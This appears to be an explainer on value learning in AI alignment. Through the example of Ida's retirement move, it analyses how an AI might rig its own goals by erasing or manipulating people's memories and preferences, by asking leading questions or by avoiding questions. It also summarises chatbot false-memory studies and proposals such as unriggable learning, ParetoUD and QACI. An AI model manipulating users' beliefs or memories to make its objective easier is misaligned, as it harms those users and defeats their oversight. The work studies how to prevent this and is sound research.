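A more basic objection is that values always belong to particular cultures. On this view, there is no common human volition hidden under what Nora learned at school. Her textbooks helped make her a northerner with northern wishes, and a different education would have produced someone with other wishes and no better claim to be the real Nora.

The results from China and Taiwan partly fit this objection. Teaching changed whom students trusted in China and which nation they identified with in Taiwan. Attitudes to ethnic minorities barely moved in China, although the phrase "Chinese ethnic group" went from one appearance in the textbooks to 100. This small change is not evidence of a universal value, because the teaching may have had an effect too small for the survey to detect.

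Yudkowsky thinks people have more in common than their arguments suggest, because hundreds of emotional drives lie behind those arguments and people rarely notice the ones they share. He also does not need all cultures to agree. He thinks it quite unlikely that there is one moral theory that would unify everyone, and he wants the AI to leave options open where humanity has not decided. If values really are particular to cultures, CEV would find little agreement and do little. This is a good answer for cultures that still disagree, but it does not help when one government's textbooks have made everybody agree.

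The invented sale suggests another answer, that Nora can condemn the expulsion by her own culture's standards. The northern government could have told children that soldiers took the valley by force. It made up a purchase and a raid instead, presumably because it expected northerners to object to a theft. If so, northerners already cared about honest dealing, and the AI can tell Nora that her government violated that value without having to find one that all of humanity shares.

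This answer works only while that standard survives. Suppose the government had spent seventy years teaching children to admire conquest. It would not have needed to invent a sale, because Nora could read the original register and feel proud. Learning the correct facts would then give her no reason to change her mind. But an AI that extrapolated her volition together with the southerners' might still find that she would come to care about what they had lost.

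## An AI that could change memories before reading people's wishes

The northern government taught Nora a false history because it wanted to keep the valley. An AI whose only aim is to satisfy people could also have a reason to change what they remember.

Suppose people's wishes take the form of utility functions, which give each outcome a number according to how much the person wants it. An AI could treat these functions as facts about the world and try to make the numbers as high as possible. In *Re: Collective Volition*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2004) points out that the AI would then alter people to have "easily satisfied utility functions". For example, someone who wants only a glass of water is easier to please than someone who wants to be loved.

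### A seaside town and a village

Ida is about to retire, and an AI will arrange her move. The AI thinks she is equally likely to want to live in a seaside town or in the village where she spent her childhood summers with her grandfather. It can find her a perfect house in the town, worth 1 to her if she wants to live there. Since her last visit, a reservoir has covered the lower half of the village, so the best house there is worth 0.4 to her if she wants the village. A house in the place she doesn't want is worth 0.

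If the AI asks her and does what she says, it can expect to achieve

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

But if the AI first erases her memory of those summers, she has no reason to choose the village, so she asks for the town and gets it. The result is worth 1 by her edited wishes, but only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 by the wishes she had that morning, because half the time she wanted the village. An AI that judges itself by her answer gains 0.3 from the erasure, while Ida loses 0.2 by her original wishes.

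If somebody interviewed Ida a year later, she would say that the AI had given her exactly what she asked for.

Erasure is an extreme method. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists milder ones, such as asking leading questions, using ambiguous words, or waiting until people are tired. An AI could get the answer "the town" from Ida by asking her on a sunny day just after a swim.

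Yudkowsky's own answer is that the AI should adopt people's utility functions instead of treating them as data. If Ida wants the village, the AI then wants it for her too, and erasing her memory would not help her get it. He doesn't think people really have utility functions, so he also wants the AI to ask what extrapolated humanity would *decide* and to treat its own decisions as an approximation to that. Such an AI has no separate goal that editing Ida could serve. But it still has to find out what Ida is like, and if it does so after somebody has edited her, it will adopt the wishes of a woman who doesn't remember the village.

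### Chatbots and pictures that changed memories

Researchers have used AI systems to add false details to people's recent memories, but nobody has shown that an AI can erase someone's memories of their childhood summers.

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. A quarter of them then took a memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of which were misleading. One mentioned the robbers' car, although they had come on foot. Some people answered on a form and some through a chatbot with a fixed script. The rest talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4, now an old model. The researchers had told this chatbot to confirm and elaborate on the false details.

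| How people answered the misleading questions | False details remembered the same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| On a form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are average shares of the five false details, not shares of people. One participant told the GPT-4 chatbot that they weren't sure any robber had a tattoo. It replied that this did not match its records, and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

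The effect lasted, but after a week the gap between the GPT-4 group and the control group, which had faced no misleading questions, had shrunk from about 26 percentage points to 16 because the control group made more mistakes. Many of the false memories may also have been weak. Chan and colleagues counted any answer on the "yes" side of a seven-point scale as a false memory, and average confidence in the GPT-4 group was about 1 on a scale from 0 to 3, though this was still twice the control group's average.

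*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI-edited pictures can give people false memories. The 200 participants looked through 24 photographs for two minutes, played Pac-Man for two minutes, and then saw a second set. For some people, an AI had edited half of the photographs in the second set, for example by adding soldiers to a scene. When asked about the originals of those photographs, people who had seen the unedited pictures twice gave answers showing false memories 18.9% of the time, compared with 31.4% for those who had seen the edits. The rate was 38.7% when the edited pictures had also been turned into short AI-generated videos. People were also more confident in their false memories after the videos, at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.5.

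In a later experiment using text, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025, *Slip Through the Chat*) gave 180 people an article to read. Some then read a summary or discussed the article with a chatbot, and in some groups the summary or chatbot included false information. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* notes that the researchers tested memory immediately and used a single article with no personal relevance to the participants.

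All three experiments therefore differ greatly from the case of Ida's summers. They involved strangers' robberies, unfamiliar photographs and an article, and none measured what people wanted afterwards. Other psychologists have found that a false memory of getting sick can put people off a food, so there is some evidence for each half of the AI's plan, but not for the whole plan. The researchers also chose the false details in these experiments, and nobody observed an AI deciding to change someone's memory to make its job easier.

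### Learning that an AI cannot rig

An AI could also avoid asking a question because of the answer it expects. Armstrong imagines one that thinks baking cakes and killing people are each 50% likely to be the right goal. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It expects that if it asks which goal is right, somebody will say baking cakes. It would then bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

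The mistake is that the AI knows what it would learn but doesn't change its values until somebody tells it. Armstrong compares this with ordinary evidence. If you know that tomorrow's newspaper will convince you that it rained in Paris, you should be convinced already. He proposes the same for values: whatever the AI does, the probability it expects to give a value later should equal the probability it gives that value now. He calls this basic rule "conservation of expected ethics", and adds that the equality should remain true given any other fact.

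Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn this idea into two general definitions. A reward function gives a number to each complete history of what the AI does and observes. A learning process is a rule that says, for each history, how likely each reward function is to be the right one. The process is *unriggable* if

Σ P(h | π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π. A policy is a plan for what to do in each situation, h is a complete history, and e(h) is the average of the reward functions that the learning process allows after h, weighted by probability. The same must hold from any point partway through. In words, the AI cannot expect to push its goal in a chosen direction.

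The process is *uninfluenceable* if it also fits this equation:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here R is a reward function and μ is a possible world, including everything about the people in it. The equation means that the state of the world determines which reward function is right, and the AI can only learn which world it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

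Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. Banking is worth 10 points and medicine 1. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, since the child only discovers what they both think. If the mother will certainly say banker and the father doctor, the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. The child would ask the mother even if doing so lowered the score for both careers by a point. If the four possible pairs of answers are equally likely, each parent has a 50% chance of saying banker, so the process is unriggable. The child can still influence it, because when the parents disagree, the answer depends on whom the child asks.

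In Ida's case, the rule "do whatever she says when asked" is riggable. If the AI just asks, the expected reward function is half town and half village, but if it first erases her memories of those summers, the expected function is all town.

An unriggable process could still allow harm. Suppose people with Ida's background all want the same place, which makes it the harder one to arrange, and the AI does not know in advance which place that is. If the AI gave her memories that reversed her preference, she would still be equally likely to choose either place, but her choice would always be the easier one to arrange. The AI would always score 1, and the original Ida would always get the wrong house. Armstrong and colleagues give a similar example in which a coin toss decides which colour an AI will play in a chess game. Before the toss, the AI can arrange to receive the reward meant for its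 opponent. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win stays at 50%, but it now only has to lose, which is much easier than winning.

They also prove that an unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward functions, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. This equivalence would do little to reassure Ida, and the counterpart may look odd. When both parents say banker, for example, it can reward one and a half times the banker's score minus half the doctor's.

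### The envelope

Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with an envelope. If an AI has to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot change its goal. If it has to maximise whatever reward is written there in an hour's time, it can write its own. It cannot change its goal if it has to maximise the reward that *would have been* in the envelope in an hour's time if nobody had switched the AI on. It can still write a message, but doing so gives it no information about what that reward would have been.

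The researchers tested the idea on a grid with twelve squares, where a simulated agent could ask a parent which career to choose, then collect money as a banker or a stethoscope as a doctor. The agent lost 0.1 points for each move. A standard agent accepted the answer of whichever parent it asked first. A counterfactual agent was to follow what the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her, which the researchers counted as the correct answer.

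| What the parents would say | What the standard agent did | Its own estimate | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asked the mother, although it knew the answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asked the father, who was closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

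The second row resembles the cake problem. The agent knew that either parent would tell it to be a doctor, so it avoided them both.

For Ida, the counterfactual goal is the place she would have named if the AI had asked her without changing her memories. If the AI erases her memories of her summers and then asks, it can't learn that place from her answer. It would have to guess, and the best guess has a value of only 0.5, so with this goal even the AI does better by asking first.

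Honest teaching creates the difficulty. Ida doesn't know about the reservoir. Suppose that if she wants the village, there is a 60% chance she will choose the town after learning about the reservoir, and that if she already wants the town, the news makes no difference. Telling her therefore pushes her answer in the same direction as erasing her summers. The table compares three ways of judging the AI, assuming it always makes the best use of what it has learned.

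| What the AI does | Judged by her final answer | Judged by what she would have said if simply asked | Judged by what she would want if she knew about the reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks her | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Erases her summers, then asks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Tells her about the reservoir, then asks | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

If the AI is judged by her final answer, telling her the truth is better than just asking her, but erasing her memories is better still. The second standard removes the reason to erase them, but it also discourages the AI from telling her anything before she answers, because doing so hides what she would have said without being told. Only the third standard gives the AI a reason to tell her the truth and no reason to erase her memories.

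The second and third standards are both uninfluenceable, so the designers can't use that property to choose between them. They have to decide that knowing about the reservoir improves Ida's judgement and that losing her memories of her summers doesn't. Yudkowsky makes the same decision with his clause "knew more".

Even this leaves the AI free to choose the lessons. It could show Ida forty true photographs of the seaside and one of the village under water. If the standard is what she would want after some honest lesson, the AI can rig the result by choosing which one. The designers would have to choose the lesson in advance or require her to hear everything relevant, which would take years for some questions.

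Armstrong and colleagues also admit that designers must work out the details of an uninfluenceable learning process in advance, because the AI can almost certainly rig any process that people can still modify while the AI is running. If the designers define "what Ida would have said" badly, they can't simply correct the definition later.

### Paying the AI not to care

Armstrong's 2015 paper describes another remedy, which lets the AI's values change but removes any profit from the change. When the AI switches from one utility function, u, to another, v, its new goal becomes

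v − E(v) + E(u)

E(v) is what the AI expects to achieve under the new function, and E(u) is what it would have expected if the change had failed. Suppose Ida has said she wants the village, so the AI expects to achieve 0.4. If it then persuades her to want the town, it expects 1 − 1 + 0.4 = 0.4, so it gains nothing by changing her mind.

This applies to every change the designers allow as an update, including changes from honest teaching. The AI has no reason to teach Ida anything unless teaching serves the wishes it is following now. If somebody else tampers with her memories in a way the update rule doesn't detect, the AI has no reason to prevent it.

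The AI also gives no weight to how well it will be able to serve her next wish. Armstrong acknowledges that it would sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now. While Ida wants the village, it would let every house in the seaside town fall down to get her a slightly better kitchen.

### Which of a person's changing wishes to follow

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of people's wishes an AI should follow, given that those wishes change anyway. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if an AI shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The AI loses 100 points for the first one, because Bob dislikes it, and gains 100 for each later one. If the AI scores each step by what Bob wants at that step and plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy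 is to convert him.

Planning only a short way ahead can remove this incentive. Suppose a house in the town would give an edited Ida 1 point a year, a house in the village would give the present Ida 0.4, and editing her loses 2 points. The extra 0.6 a year makes up for that loss after about three years and four months, so an AI that plans three years ahead would leave her alone, while one that plans four years ahead would edit her. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that when a person has two possible sets of wishes and is easier to satisfy on average after a permanent change, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always favour the change. But planning only a short way ahead can also be harmful. A recommendation system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, even though users later lose trust in it.

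They then compare eight objectives. To apply these to Ida, suppose the AI knows that she wants the village but would prefer the town if she either forgot her summers or heard about the reservoir.

| Objective | Whose wishes count | What the AI does for Ida |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Changes her wish, by either method |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Changes her wish, by either method |
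| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Finds her a house in the village |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | Finds her a house in the village, unless she would have heard about the reservoir anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the AI must not affect them | Finds her a house in the village and tells her nothing |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, ignoring the future | Finds her a house in the village, because changing her wish brings no immediate gain |
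| Privileged reward | Those of one version of her that the designers choose | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version of her she could become | May do nothing |

None of the first six objectives makes the AI act as a good friend would, by telling Ida about the reservoir and leaving her memories alone. Under the first two, telling her the truth and erasing her memories are equally good ways to change her wish. The next four give the AI no reason to do either.

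Initial reward has other problems. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who has unhealthy patterns of thought and currently approves of them. If developers train a therapy chatbot on his current preferences, it may encourage those patterns even if he would later have questioned them. Another man, Derek, wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that follows his initial wish will make him a poet and keep him one, even though he is miserable.

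Carroll and colleagues class CEV as a privileged reward because it judges everything by one chosen version of people's wishes. If the designers choose the Ida who knows about the reservoir, the AI will find her a house in the town. It may not tell her why, since the objective concerns what the informed Ida would want and doesn't require informing the real Ida. The designers would have to add to the objective that Ida also wants to understand what is happening to her.

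Their own proposal, ParetoUD, lets the AI act only if every set of wishes the person could come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that no other policy could improve on for one set of wishes without making things worse for another. This allows teaching that every version of Ida would welcome. But if a move to the wrong place is slightly worse for her than staying where she is, the present Ida objects to the town and the Ida with no summers objects to the village, so the AI does nothing. The second Ida can therefore block a house for the real one, even though she would exist only if the AI edited the real Ida's memory. Carroll and colleagues recognise that the rule may often permit only inaction.

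They do not think AI systems should avoid all influence, since people use tutors and therapy chatbots in order to change. They also point out that influence that looks sinister in one example can look desirable in another with the same mathematics but a different story. The numbers for Ida would be identical whether the AI removed a true memory or a false one that somebody had planted. Anyone using the formulas therefore needs a separate judgement about which kinds of influence are legitimate.

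### Describing people before the AI starts

The designers could also describe Ida before they switch the AI on, taking S in V = E(S, K, M) from the day before. S would then include her summers, and nothing the AI did to her afterwards could remove them from S.

This works better than initial reward because the extrapolation can still improve Ida's wishes. The AI can work out what Ida, as she was that day, would want if somebody told her about the reservoir, without first changing the real Ida. Honest teaching happens inside the extrapolation, so it cannot make the real Ida easier to please.

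No one can yet record a person's complete state, though. In practice the designers would have diaries, interviews and perhaps brain scans, and the AI would have to fill in the rest later. They would also have to define the goal as what Ida wanted on that day, not as whatever the files now contain. If the files set the goal, the AI could change it by editing them instead of Ida. Keeping a sealed copy out of the AI's reach would help. So would publishing a checksum, a short code calculated from a file, because an altered file would almost certainly produce a different code. But a checksum can only reveal that a file has changed, not restore the original.

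The starting date also preserves any changes to memories or records made before it. If an earlier chatbot had convinced Ida that her grandfather was cruel, S would include that false memory. A ruler who knew the date in advance could rewrite the textbooks before then.

People also keep changing after the chosen date. Ida may spend ten years by the sea and come to love it for reasons she could not have understood at 65. A child born after the date has no starting state. The designers could take a new description every ten years, but then the AI could influence people between readings. Carroll and colleagues make this point about retraining an AI on people's latest preferences. Once the AI has influenced someone, that person may ask for more of the same. Choosing a date was already difficult for Margo, whose illness came on gradually, and it is harder for a whole population that will live with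 the AI for decades.

### Goals defined by a past record

In *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity* (2012), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more exact way of tying an AI's goal to the past. Indirect normativity means giving an AI a procedure for working out what to value instead of a list of values. His procedure has three main steps:

1. Researchers record a large amount of data about one person's brain or behaviour. The definition then considers all the computer programs that could have produced this data and gives more weight to simpler ones. These programs serve as a mathematical model of the person.
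2. The definition imagines this model in a setting with enormous computing power and as much time to think as it needs.
3. The model eventually writes down a utility function, which becomes the AI's goal.

This procedure has a definite mathematical result even if nobody runs it, just as a digit of pi has a definite value before anyone calculates it. The AI has to estimate that result as well as it can. If Ida supplied the data last year, erasing her memory today would not change the result.

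However, the data may not capture everything about her. If Ida never thought about her grandfather while the instruments were running, a model with those summers and a model without them might fit the recordings equally well. The simpler model would count for more, and it might be the one without the summers, in which case long reflection would not restore them.

Tamsin Leake, another alignment researcher, later proposed the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), which uses a real event instead of a model built from recordings. Before anyone switches the AI on, Ida receives a file of random characters, the "question". She has a fixed time, perhaps a day, to write a second file, the "answer". The AI later finds this event in its model of the past, replaces the random characters there with a real question, and works out what Ida would then have written in the second file.

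A day is not long enough to settle what an AI should do with the world, so one imagined Ida can pass her work to another. Her answer might contain a new question and her notes so far, which become the first file in another imagined day. Thousands of imagined days can add up to one long investigation this way, although Ida lives through only one real day and the AI estimates the rest.

In both proposals, the goal depends on an event that has already happened, like the reward somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago. If the AI burned Ida's old diaries, it would only make her answer harder to estimate. Forging them would be equally pointless, because the AI would mislead only itself.

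### A new question in an old file

Leake's proposal changes one file and leaves the rest of the morning unchanged. Because this is an intervention rather than a backtracking change, other traces of the old file may survive and contradict the new one. The real Ida never faces these conflicts, but the AI has to work out what she would do about them.

Suppose Ida created the random file at 8:55 and remembers that it began with "7QX". At nine she opens it and finds a question about how an AI should treat people's memories. Random characters practically never form a sentence, so she will conclude that someone has replaced the file. If nobody has told her about the plan, she may spend the day looking for a hacker. If she knows about it, she may realise that she is the imagined Ida and that her answer could guide a powerful AI. She might then answer more carefully, or be too upset to think about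 anything except whether she exists. In either case, the AI learns what Ida would write in very strange circumstances.

The office computer may have backed up the original file at 8:58. Ida could then compare the two versions and prove that somebody changed one. Worse, a program that repairs damaged files might put the random characters back before she can read the question. A backup also makes it harder for the AI to find the right event, because its model of the past contains the same random characters in two places. If it changes the wrong copy, Ida sees no question.

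**A colleague.** Ida's colleague Paul may have watched her create the file. When she shows him the question, he says it wasn't there five minutes ago and advises her not to reply. She trusts Paul, so her answer file says only that she has reported a security problem. An AI that took this as her considered view would learn nothing about what she wants.

The definition could also specify changes to the backup and both people's memories, but that would mean editing Ida's mind to find out what she wants. It could instead move the change back to 8:55, so that the question appears as soon as the file exists. All the later copies and memories would then agree, though Ida and Paul would wonder why a random-number generator had written a sentence. Or it could suppose that Paul typed the question on purpose. That is believable, but Paul would need a reason to ask, and his reason might affect what Ida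 wrote.

These contradictions are easier to prevent when planning the real day. A machine could create the file without showing it to anyone or backing it up. Ida could work alone, knowing beforehand that she might find a real question and should answer it if she does. The new file would then conflict with almost nothing she knew. But if she works alone, nobody will be there to correct her. If Ida falsely remembers her grandfather saying that nobody should ever refuse a gift, she may write that into her answer without her brother there to tell her that their grandfather never said it.

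The question can include honest teaching. The file might contain information about the reservoir before the question of where Ida would like to live, and a later imagined day might begin with a whole shelf of history books. The AI can't use this to rig the result as long as the designers write the first question and the imagined Idas write all the others. But a goal based on a day when Ida was 65 doesn't automatically account for what the real Ida learns afterwards, for example if she takes up sailing at 70 and wants to live by the sea.

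Ida could write that day that the AI should ask her again whenever it has something to arrange, and should follow her latest answer unless somebody has tampered with her memory. The AI could not change this instruction, but it would have a reason to influence her later answers because they would count again. Whether the instruction protected her would depend on what she meant by tampering. If she mentioned only erasure, the AI could leave her memories of her summers intact and still try to influence her answer by showing her forty photographs of the sea.
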